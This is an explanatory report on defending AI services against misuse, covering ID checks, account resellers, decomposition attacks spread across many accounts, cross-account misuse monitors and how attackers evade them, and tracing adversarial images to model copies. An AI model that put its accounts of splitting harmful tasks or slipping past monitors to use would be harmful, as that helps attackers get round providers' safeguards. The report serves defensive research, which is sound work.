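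An attacker with stolen credentials can get past all of these checks. An API key is a long password that a program sends with every request, and anyone who copies it can use the account under its owner's verified name. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell access to them. If the photo site traced an attack to a hijacked account, it would identify the innocent owner instead of the attacker.

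### The price of 97 accounts

The attack that cost Chen and colleagues' detector the most trouble used up 97 accounts per adversarial example, or about 128 if one counts the accounts spent on failed attempts. Here is the bill at three prices, which roughly correspond to a phone check, a card check and an account that is hard to get:

| Price of an account | 97 accounts | 128 accounts |
|---|---|---|
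| $0.10 | $9.70 | $12.80 |
| $10 | $970 | $1,280 |
| $200 | $19,400 | $25,600 |

At ten cents, the accounts cost less than the queries, which cost about $20 at Google's prices. Phone verification would hardly deter this attacker.

If accounts cost $200 each, an attacker who could predict each detection would keep one account and flush the detector's memory instead of buying new ones, for about $1,500 in total. Each flush costs $15, so raising the price of an account above $15 gives no further protection against this attacker unless the detector stores queries for a fixed time.

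Now suppose that each account needs a different real person. If people will lend their face for $200, the bill is still $19,400, but the attacker also has to find 97 of them. Each one can report the scheme. If the chance that any one person does so is 2%, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.98^{97} \approx 14\%.$$

At 5% per person, it falls to 0.7%. If the provider remembers faces, the attacker also needs new people for each adversarial example, so ten examples would need 970 people.

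This arithmetic makes identity checks look somewhat more effective than they are. The people may deal only with a middleman and not know who the attacker is, in which case a report leads nowhere. Forged documents require no people at all, although if one in ten passed, a forger would need about 970 attempts to get 97 accounts, and the provider would see nearly 900 failures. The larger limitation is that only some attacks use up this many accounts. Someone who builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and uploads it once needs only one account.

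### Fraudulent account networks

The largest networks of fraudulent accounts that providers have described were built to copy models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or some 670 per account. The companies wanted the answers as training data, so these weren't evasion attacks, but anyone searching for adversarial examples could use the same supply of accounts.

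Much of that supply came from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. At ten cents each, 24,000 accounts would cost $2,400. At $200 each, they would cost $4.8 million, which a company that trains large language models could still afford, but it would find it much harder to recruit 24,000 people willing to show their passports.

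Anthropic found that fraudsters most often used accounts for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened the checks on all three. These accounts attract fraudsters because they come with special access or free credit. According to Okta, Anthropic gives startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credit, and Google offers up to $350,000. Okta found a reseller that offered cheap access to Claude and claimed to fund it with startup credit.

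Another reseller, Poison Claude, told its customers that it pooled accounts with new-customer credit and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. An attacker who buys from such a service pays less than an honest customer and never appears in the provider's records. But the attacker has to trust the reseller, which can read every prompt and may sell what it reads. Sellers also cheat buyers. One offered Okta's researchers a newly created account on the AI video service for $40, but the offer was a scam.

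Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers also use automated sign-ups, free trials and constantly changing accounts to get anonymous access to the better models.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and Okta found that Chinese-language resellers seem to outnumber English-language ones and operate on a much larger scale. Many of their customers presumably aren't attackers and just want a good coding assistant. But their payments fund the infrastructure, and their requests make an attacker's harder to pick out.

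### Providers' checks in 2026

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do so. Most users never see the check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The wording is vague, perhaps deliberately, since attackers could use a precise list to avoid the check.

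An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. A user whose check fails can try again several times and then ask Anthropic for help.

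OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes separate checks for businesses and individuals, and a customer may need one or both. The business check compares the application with official registration or tax records. In the personal check, each person can verify only one account or organisation, which forces an attacker to find a new person for every account. Anyone who tries more than once may be blocked. OpenAI's staff can't override or explain a result, but a customer who fails keeps the access they already had.

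OpenAI sets extra requirements for people who want help with security work that its models would normally refuse. Its programme for them, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and further know-your-customer checks. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, which makes it much harder to steal or share a verified login.

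Programs still use API keys, which people can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models, OpenAI therefore also requires customers to register the network addresses their requests will come from, so a thief with only the key couldn't use it from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside other safeguards.

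Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, admits organisations instead of individuals. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms as the first groups to get access, and reports more than 650 partners at launch. Each partner must restrict the tools to its own security staff and use protections such as multi-factor login. Google relies on partners to know which of their employees is sending a request. That seems reasonable for a hospital network or a national cyber agency, but it leaves out independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

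Okta wants providers to require passkeys from everyone. A passkey is a login secret stored on a device or in a password manager, and Okta has not seen one used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. This may only be because few services require passkeys at sign-up, so fraudsters haven't needed them. A passkey also shows only that the same credential is being used again, and doesn't identify its owner.

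### US rules on identifying cloud customers

Banks must identify their customers, and American officials have tried to extend this "know your customer" duty to cloud computing companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA policy database, lists the proposal as not enacted.

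The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The act would let the Commerce Department regulate the use of advanced chips over the internet as it regulates their export. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

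Although the first of these bills still hadn't become law, the Commerce Department introduced a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier must assume that it does, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also doubts that the department has the legal authority for every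 part of the rule.

These duties fall on companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, and are meant to identify which companies use a lot of it. They would not tell the photo site who uploads its pictures. They might expose someone who rents a data centre to copy a large language model, but a substitute for a small image classifier needs so little computing power that its owner would never be noticed.

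The GUARD Act, a US bill about children's use of chatbots, would require every chatbot user to have an account and prove their age, for example with a government ID. Existing accounts would be frozen until their owners proved their age. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. The bill limits what data companies may collect and forbids them to pass it on, so a provider couldn't necessarily use these age checks to trace attackers.

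### Leaked documents

A stolen password is easy to change, but a stolen passport scan stays useful to criminals until the passport expires, and a stolen face scan can stay useful indefinitely. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

Anthropic says its contractor Persona holds the images, encrypts them in transit and storage, and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. This keeps passports out of Anthropic's own systems, but contractors can be breached too, as Discord's was. Users on OpenAI's forum also describe being sent through Persona's checks, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both companies.

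Failed checks may also lead users to send identity documents through the wrong channels. In *Organization could not be verified*, a customer paying $200 says they emailed a picture of their passport to OpenAI's support address after their passport, driving licence and national ID all failed. Another user warned people not to do this, because OpenAI's support staff don't handle verification. OpenAI now tells customers not to type identity documents into its help search.

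### People whose papers don't pass

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject digital driving licences, photocopies and temporary paper IDs, which may be all that someone has if their wallet was recently stolen. OpenAI accepts documents only from a list of supported countries, while Anthropic says it accepts them from most countries. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asks whether having a Russian passport disqualifies someone wherever they live, and can't find a clear answer from OpenAI or Persona.

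A valid document can also fail for trivial reasons. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer says they submitted a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so they couldn't try again with their passport. These individual complaints are unverified and don't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with OpenAI's statement that staff can't override a result.

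The providers' best defense of verification is that most people can keep using their services without it. OpenAI lets customers who fail verification keep their existing models and features. That is reasonable for someone who wanted to try a new model, but it doesn't help a developer whose product depends on that model.

Users who comply with verification can also lose their accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic listed an unsupported location and being under 18 among the reasons it might ban someone after verification. A student in an unsupported country could therefore hand over a real ID and still lose the account. An attacker using an ID borrowed from an eligible adult would not be banned on these grounds.

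### Sensitive questions and security research

People may not ask a chatbot about an illness, an abusive partner or a banned political party if the company running it has a copy of their passport. Questions that nobody asked are hard to measure, so the evidence is indirect. Okta lists anonymity, along with price and access, among the reasons people buy from resellers. If identity checks drive more people to resellers for privacy, those people could end up with less of it, because the reseller sees everything they write and has made no promises about keeping it private.

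Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and that it doesn't share the data for marketing. It does hand over data when the law requires it, and that exception may matter more to a dissident than the rest of the policy.

A security researcher who tests a model for weaknesses sends much the same queries as an attacker, so without some form of vetting a cautious provider would have to refuse them both. Daybreak gives verified researchers help that others don't get. But it isn't available in every region, and individuals have to buy a security key and keep it safe. If they lose all their keys and recovery codes, they may lose the account permanently.

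Researchers who meet every requirement can still lose access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI discovered a technical problem in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited the users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* lists 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, for which Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

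In both periods, about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them, but the totals don't show which.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate is probably higher, because some people who were wrongly banned will have given up or opened another account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate is surely far too high, since someone running a bot farm with 20,000 accounts has little reason to appeal. The number of honest people who lost an account is somewhere between the two figures. These totals cover bans for every reason, so few of them may have anything to do with evasion attacks or identity checks.

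Banned users can appeal through a form, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says those with personal accounts can still log in to export their data. This helps less when a ban covers a whole organisation, as some companies have reported, because every employee loses access while the appeal is pending.

Identity checks make a mistaken ban more serious. At present, an honest person who is banned by mistake can open another account with a new email address. If a provider ties accounts to faces and allows one per person, that person can't return any more than a banned attacker can.

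### Lost customers

Discord expanded its age checks to include face scans and ID early in 2026, then delayed the wider rollout after users objected. Help Net Security expected Anthropic's checks to be unpopular too, partly because the company had built its reputation on privacy and its main competitors' chatbots didn't ask for ID. Users who are asked for a passport can switch to one of those chatbots.

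Anthropic has tried to limit the damage by checking few people and keeping the checks quick. In June it said that verification usually took less than five minutes. Suppose a service has a million honest users, and 5% of those asked for ID leave instead. The service would lose 50,000 users if it checked everyone, but only 500 if it checked just the 10,000 whose behaviour looked suspicious. But it would then have no verified name for the other 990,000, or for any attacker who avoided suspicion.

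## Attacks spread across many accounts

A language model can help with a harmful task without answering a harmful request. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can ask for help with small technical jobs that any system administrator might need, then combine the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. None of the requests is a jailbreak, because the provider hasn't trained the model to refuse any of them. Adversarial training doesn't solve this, because a model that refused these requests would also refuse administrators who need the same help.

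The provider can notice such an attack only by looking at several requests together. The pieces of a harmful task may have little in common, unlike the near-identical queries of an image attack. If the pieces also come from many accounts that one party secretly runs (Sybil accounts), the provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can see the task.

### Judging users instead of requests

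*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models get wrong. The simulated attacker uses a weak model to split up each question and combine a strong model's answers to the parts. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of the 50 biology questions, mostly because it refused to answer. When the attacker split the questions up, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions are multiple-choice, so luck accounts for some of the correct answers, but the weak model alone did no better than guessing.

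Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, Meta's model for spotting unsafe prompts, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the pieces of split-up questions. Further training on examples of both attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The next step was to judge a user's whole history. A detector that reads only the latest queries, like an image detector with a short memory, loses track of a user who sends enough harmless ones in between. Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a Llama model of 70 billion weights, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller retrained Llama Guard. Attackers who sent mostly harmless queries could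 still increase every detector's false alarms.

All of this assumes the provider can link a user's requests to a stable identifier, such as an account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but they reply that switching takes money and effort and may look unusual. They suggest providers make disposable identities harder to get.

Misuse is difficult to detect in time even within a single conversation, where the provider knows that everything belongs together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at identifying which conversations contained a harmful task split into smaller parts, with an AUC of 0.95. But timing also matters, because a warning that comes after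 an agent has sent off stolen data is too late to get it back. Every monitor did poorly on split-up tasks when tested on whether its first warning came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task.

### A monitor that compares accounts

In May 2026, some of the same researchers published a monitor that doesn't need a stable identifier. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, process each new request in four steps:

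1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations, from all accounts. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
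4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has gathered several moderately suspicious conversations from other accounts, the monitor escalates. A second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Comparing each conversation with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Most requests don't reach the fourth step, so the wait for about 99% of requests was close to the wait under a standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately.

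To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had a weaker model split difficult security exercises among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. The standard monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, at settings where it caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation.

They then hid the attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. In this table, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

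| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helps, but less so as ordinary traffic grows. To catch around 85% of campaigns, the monitor had to refuse about 3% of harmless conversations when there were ten for each harmful one, and 4.3% when there were a hundred. Brown and colleagues report that its lead over the standard monitor also narrows. A real service presumably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the benefit there could be even smaller.

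False alarms are also a problem. One of the streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the harmless conversations.

It also catches attacks earlier. At the 4.3% setting, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection in the slowest cases, compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

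Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, with a full view of its scores and clusters. They found that the pieces of an attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues then let each request belong to more than one cluster. To their surprise, the monitor also helps against ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it after they switch accounts. They concede that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still get part of a task done.

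*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by ignoring accounts altogether. It uses one encoder trained to place the pieces of a harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. A second encoder, without this training, reduces false alarms about honest users whose requests merely share a subject. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful tasks it hadn't seen before, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Four months later, its lead author published a proof that defences of this kind have a hard limit.

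### Two worlds that look the same

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that are easy to confuse: whether the service can tell that requests come from the same party (linkability), and who ends up with the answers.

Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of a harmful task. They may belong to three strangers who each need one piece for honest work, or to one attacker who needs all three. If the service can't link the accounts, it receives the same requests in both cases, so even a better monitor can't tell the cases apart. Reading the model's answers doesn't help either, because the model produces them from those same requests.

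The service can still block some requests and accept that it will sometimes block honest users. Suppose a harmful task has four parts, and the service blocks 1% of requests for such parts at random. All four get through with probability

$$0.99^4 \approx 96\%.$$

A better plan is to concentrate on one part, since the attacker needs all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker gets one try per part and nothing distinguishes their requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate that any defender can achieve is

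$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

$B$ is the average number of harmless requests the defender blocks during an attack. For a single task, $D$ is the number of harmless requests for its least popular part. The defender achieves this rate by blocking, with some fixed probability, everyone who asks for that part.

If ten honest users ask for each of the four parts, there are 40 harmless requests. Blocking 1% of them gives $B = 0.4$, and $D$ is 10, so the attack still succeeds 96% of the time and the better plan gains almost nothing. But if only one honest user wants one of the parts and 13 want each of the others, $D$ is 1 and the success rate falls to 60%. Tasks that need a part few honest users request are therefore easier to defend against.

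### Regular customers and newcomers

The provider can use account information to distinguish attackers from honest users when the requests alone are not enough. Suppose the honest users who want a certain part are regular customers who ask for it every week, while the attacker uses new accounts. The provider can then supply that part to the regular customers and refuse it to new accounts.

Sun and colleagues simulated attacks spread across many accounts, using 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. When the harmless requests came from stable, recognisable groups, refusing newcomers stopped every attack and blocked only 0.80% of the harmless requests. When each honest user also arrived through a new account, stopping every attack required blocking 17.54% of the harmless requests. By the formula above, a provider willing to block only 1% could then reduce the attack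 success rate to about 94% at best. When the harmless requests were assigned to groups at random, the median attack success rate at the 1% limit was 80%.

The favourable case no longer holds once attackers can retry. If a service blocked half of all requests at random, an attacker with five tries at each part of a four-part task would still complete it 88% of the time. The attacker also learns something from each refusal about which requests get through, while the provider doesn't learn whether it refused an attacker or an honest user.

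A provider that refuses newcomers every time they ask also refuses honest newcomers who try again. Every refusal counts towards the 1% limit, so the provider can apply this rule only some of the time. With the most recognisable groups, the attacker's success rate then rises from zero to 37% with two tries and 92% with sixteen.

This last result depends on counting refused requests. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts honest tasks that permanently fail, where the number of tries makes no difference. An honest newcomer who gets sixteen refusals has lost one answer, the same as someone who gives up after the first. A provider willing to turn away about 0.8% of these honest users could therefore keep the favourable defence, at least until attackers bought established accounts. So the theorem doesn't show that retries defeat every defence a provider could accept, though they do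 defeat any defence that lets some version of each part through, since the attacker can keep trying until they find it.

### The test of ten policies

The 91 tasks are synthetic programming jobs for cyberattacks, which the researchers ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused all the complete tasks but answered requests for their 365 parts. The team also collected 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations. They counted a defence as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched harmless requests, which ask for the same parts as an attack, and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

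They tested ten policies, including no defence at all and an idealised policy that knows exactly which part each request would supply. These are some of the results for attackers with one try per part:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
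| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |

TwinGate and the clustering policy blocked nothing because the only settings that met both limits let everything through. The idealised policy stopped every attack, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account instead, every attack succeeded because each part of an attack came from a new account.

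On 11 families of tasks that the defences hadn't seen, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first try when matched harmless requests were plentiful. With two tries, all attacks succeeded.

Sun and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a working defence. In this check, two simple policies kept the success rate to 9% and zero, but a single retry raised both to about 99%.

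### What the result depends on

For each part, the researchers took a set of requests that would all supply it and rotated which one counted as the attacker's, without changing the policies' inputs. This follows from the theory, in which attackers can word their requests however they like, but it also means that no policy had a fair chance of telling attackers from honest users. The experiment shows how the theorem applies to realistic text and real detectors, but it isn't independent evidence that real attackers are indistinguishable from everyone else. A monitor can still use any habit that sets them apart.

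The result also depends on how many honest users want the same parts, which nobody has measured. Language models wrote the matched requests, and the researchers chose how many to include. When they included one per attack request instead of nearly 12, the running-summary policy limited attackers to a 40% success rate on the first try, but five tries raised it to 84%.

The 1% limit applies only to matched requests, which may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one simulation, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless requests. The idealised policy blocked about a quarter of these matched requests, or roughly 155 per million harmless requests. Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting understates the burden of the defence, because the refusals all fall on people who need those particular answers. Still, a provider might reasonably accept these refusals for its most dangerous tasks,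 especially if honest specialists can get access by verifying who they are. However, a real provider does not know exactly what each request would supply, and it has no complete list of harmful tasks.

The individual defences' scores deserve less weight than the theorem. Four policies, including the adapted clustering monitor, relied on a small judge model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matched harmless requests, those characters contained background text preceding the question. The original monitor from May had a stronger judge and also had access to the agents' actions, so the table provides little evidence of how it would perform. TwinGate had a similar handicap, but it still blocked nothing after the researchers repaired it.

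The success rates also leave out tasks that can't be split up successfully. The team screened 491 tasks without a monitor, and only 262 worked when they sent the parts separately and combined the answers.

Finally, the theorem assumes the attacker has as many unlinkable accounts as they want. Real attackers are often careless. For example, Anthropic linked accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But linking accounts doesn't always stop a campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that after the company banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts.

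### Identities, prices and outputs

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs more than the requests themselves. It could link identities reliably, make it harder to create new identities and retry, or control what users can do with the outputs, for example by running generated code only in a restricted environment.

Charging for new accounts would stop these attacks on its own only if the price were very high. In the tests on unseen tasks, attackers with up to five tries per part used about 3.5 accounts per task against most policies, and 5.4 against the policy that made them work hardest. At $200 each, 3.5 accounts would cost only about $700. If each person were limited to one account, the attacker would need to recruit only about four people. The best adaptive attack on Chen and colleagues' image detector, by contrast, needed 97 accounts.

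## Tracing an attack to a model copy, an account or a person

A provider sometimes learns of an attack only when someone later finds an altered picture that got past its filter. An investigator may then have to work out which copy of the model the attacker used to make the picture, which account sent it, and who controlled that account. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, because an attacker can make a picture using one customer's copy and send it through another customer's account, and either customer's account may be stolen.

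### A different copy for each customer

Tracing an attack to a model copy is useful when a company sells one classifier to many customers, for example inside cars. An attacker can buy a car, query its classifier thousands of times to find a sticker that makes it misread a road sign, and put that sticker on a real sign. Other cars encounter only the finished sticker. If all the cars run identical models, the attack works on all of them, and the company can't tell from the sticker whose car the attacker used.

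*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023; not the team that developed TRADES) proposes selling each buyer a slightly different model. The simplest way is to train every copy from scratch with different random choices. When copies were trained this way on CIFAR-10, only 5.5% of the adversarial examples that the Boundary Attack found on one copy also fooled another, compared with 27.0% for the GeoDA attack. Each copy took about an hour to train.

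Their less computationally demanding method trains one model and adds a small component to each copy, containing secret patterns unique to the buyer. The component ties each class to some of these patterns. An attacker who pushes up the score for "cat" mostly increases the picture's match with that buyer's "cat" patterns, which have no effect on anyone else's copy. The share of attacks that also worked on other copies fell to 3.7% for the Boundary Attack and 9.2% for GeoDA. A new copy needs two kilobytes of storage and no training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 96.3% to 94.5%.

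Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to stop attacks from spreading. They mention tracing only as future work, reasoning that an adversarial example should carry an imprint of the model copy it came from.

### The tracer

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, built a method that reads such an imprint. Each customer's model $M_i$ adds together the scores from a main classifier $C$, which is the same for everyone, and a small network $T_i$, the tracer, which differs between customers:

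$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha\,T_i(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small, so the tracer rarely changes the answer for an ordinary picture. At $\alpha = 0.15$, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.30% to 94.07%.

Fang and colleagues train the tracer so that very faint noise changes its output sharply, which makes it easier to manipulate than the main classifier. An attacker looking for the smallest change that turns "dog" into "cat" therefore changes the tracer's output a lot. All customers have the same tracer network, but its outputs are in a different order for each customer, so a change that raises the score for "cat" in one copy may raise the score for "truck" in another.

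To find the source of an adversarial example, the investigator takes these steps:

1. Run the picture through every copy.
2. In each copy, take the highest-scoring class as the attacker's false label and the runner-up as the probable true label.
3. Subtract the tracer's score for the true label from its score for the false one.
4. Pick the copy with the largest difference.

Suppose the tracer in copy A gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" −0.7, a difference of 1.5. In copy B the scores are 0.1 and 0.2, a difference of −0.1. Copy A is the likely source, and the investigator doesn't need the original picture to work this out.

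This table gives the share of adversarial examples that Fang and colleagues traced to the right copy, using ResNet classifiers and $\alpha = 0.15$. All four attacks use only the labels the model outputs. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and mini-ImageNet contains photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack | Copies | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 5 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
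| HopSkipJump | 5 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| QEBA | 5 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| SurFree | 5 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 10 | 97.3% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| QEBA | 10 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

SurFree is the hardest attack to trace because it follows the geometry of the decision boundary instead of estimating a gradient, so the tracer may not influence it. With a weaker tracer ($\alpha = 0.05$), tracing accuracy against SurFree on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.3%. The tracers also need their special training. When Fang and colleagues used random, untrained networks as tracers for five copies, they traced between 14.9% and 32.6% of HopSkipJump examples, compared with 20% for guessing.

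Doubling the number of copies from five to ten made little difference, but a car maker has far more than ten customers. If every wrong copy had the same independent chance of outscoring the right one, 96% accuracy with ten copies would become

$$0.96^{999/9} \approx 1\%$$

with a thousand. This is too pessimistic, since a few difficult pictures probably cause most of the errors, but the tests give no figure for large numbers of customers. Reordering the outputs also yields only 90 sufficiently different copies when there are ten classes. Scrambling the picture before it enters the tracer allows many more.

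The figures in the table include many attacks that would have harmed nobody else. Of 1,000 HopSkipJump examples on CIFAR-10, 892 fooled only the copy they came from, so an investigator can trace them just by checking which copy misclassifies the image. The results for examples that also fooled another copy matter most, because only those attacks have victims. The method traced 81 of the 108 such examples from HopSkipJump, or 75%. It did better with QEBA, tracing 322 of 342.

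The calculation always points to a customer, even if the attacker used an unrelated model and every customer is innocent. A careful provider would therefore accuse someone only when the difference in step 3 is large. In one test on CIFAR-10, the best cut-off would have flagged a share of guilty copies 92.5 percentage points higher than the share of innocent ones. For example, it might flag 96% of guilty copies and 3.5% of innocent ones, which would mean 35 false suspects among 1,000 innocent customers.

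### The random mask

*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) puts the identifying mark at the model's input. Each customer's copy blanks out a secret, random selection of the picture's values before classifying it. Changing a blanked value can't affect the answer, so an attacker gains nothing by doing it. The attacker's alterations should therefore be smallest at the values that the attacked copy blanks out.

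Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project that Minhao Cheng supervised, explain how to score the suspects when the original picture is available. Subtracting it from the adversarial example gives the change $\delta$. The score of customer $j$ is the average size of the change over the values that their copy blanks:

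$$s_j = \frac{\sum_k m_{j,k}\,|\delta_k|}{\sum_k m_{j,k}},$$

where $m_{j,k}$ is 1 if copy $j$ blanks value $k$ and 0 otherwise. The customer with the lowest score is the suspect. Say the attacker changed four values by 0.001, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.002. If copy A blanks the first and last values, its score is 0.0015. If copy B blanks the first and third, its score is 0.0205, so the evidence points to A.

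Making a new copy takes fairly little training, because the provider retrains only the model's first few layers and shares the rest among all customers. Cheng and colleagues' published code demonstrates this with 50 copies. It also includes a version for investigators who don't have the original picture. The photo site may need that version, because it may never have received the original of a violent picture. An investigator looking into an altered road sign can photograph a clean one.

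In their own tests with ten model copies and the original picture, Hu, Cheng and Dou identified a lone attacker in 91.0% to 97.4% of cases, depending on the attack, the network and the pictures. They counted only examples that fooled at least one other copy, which is a harder test than the one behind the tracer's overall figures.

The mask can noticeably reduce accuracy, though. Their copies blanked about half of all values, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 89.7% with one network and from 91.0% to 80.9% with another. The larger drop is about the same as the drop from adversarial training in Eykholt and colleagues' test, but adversarial training at least makes the model harder to fool.

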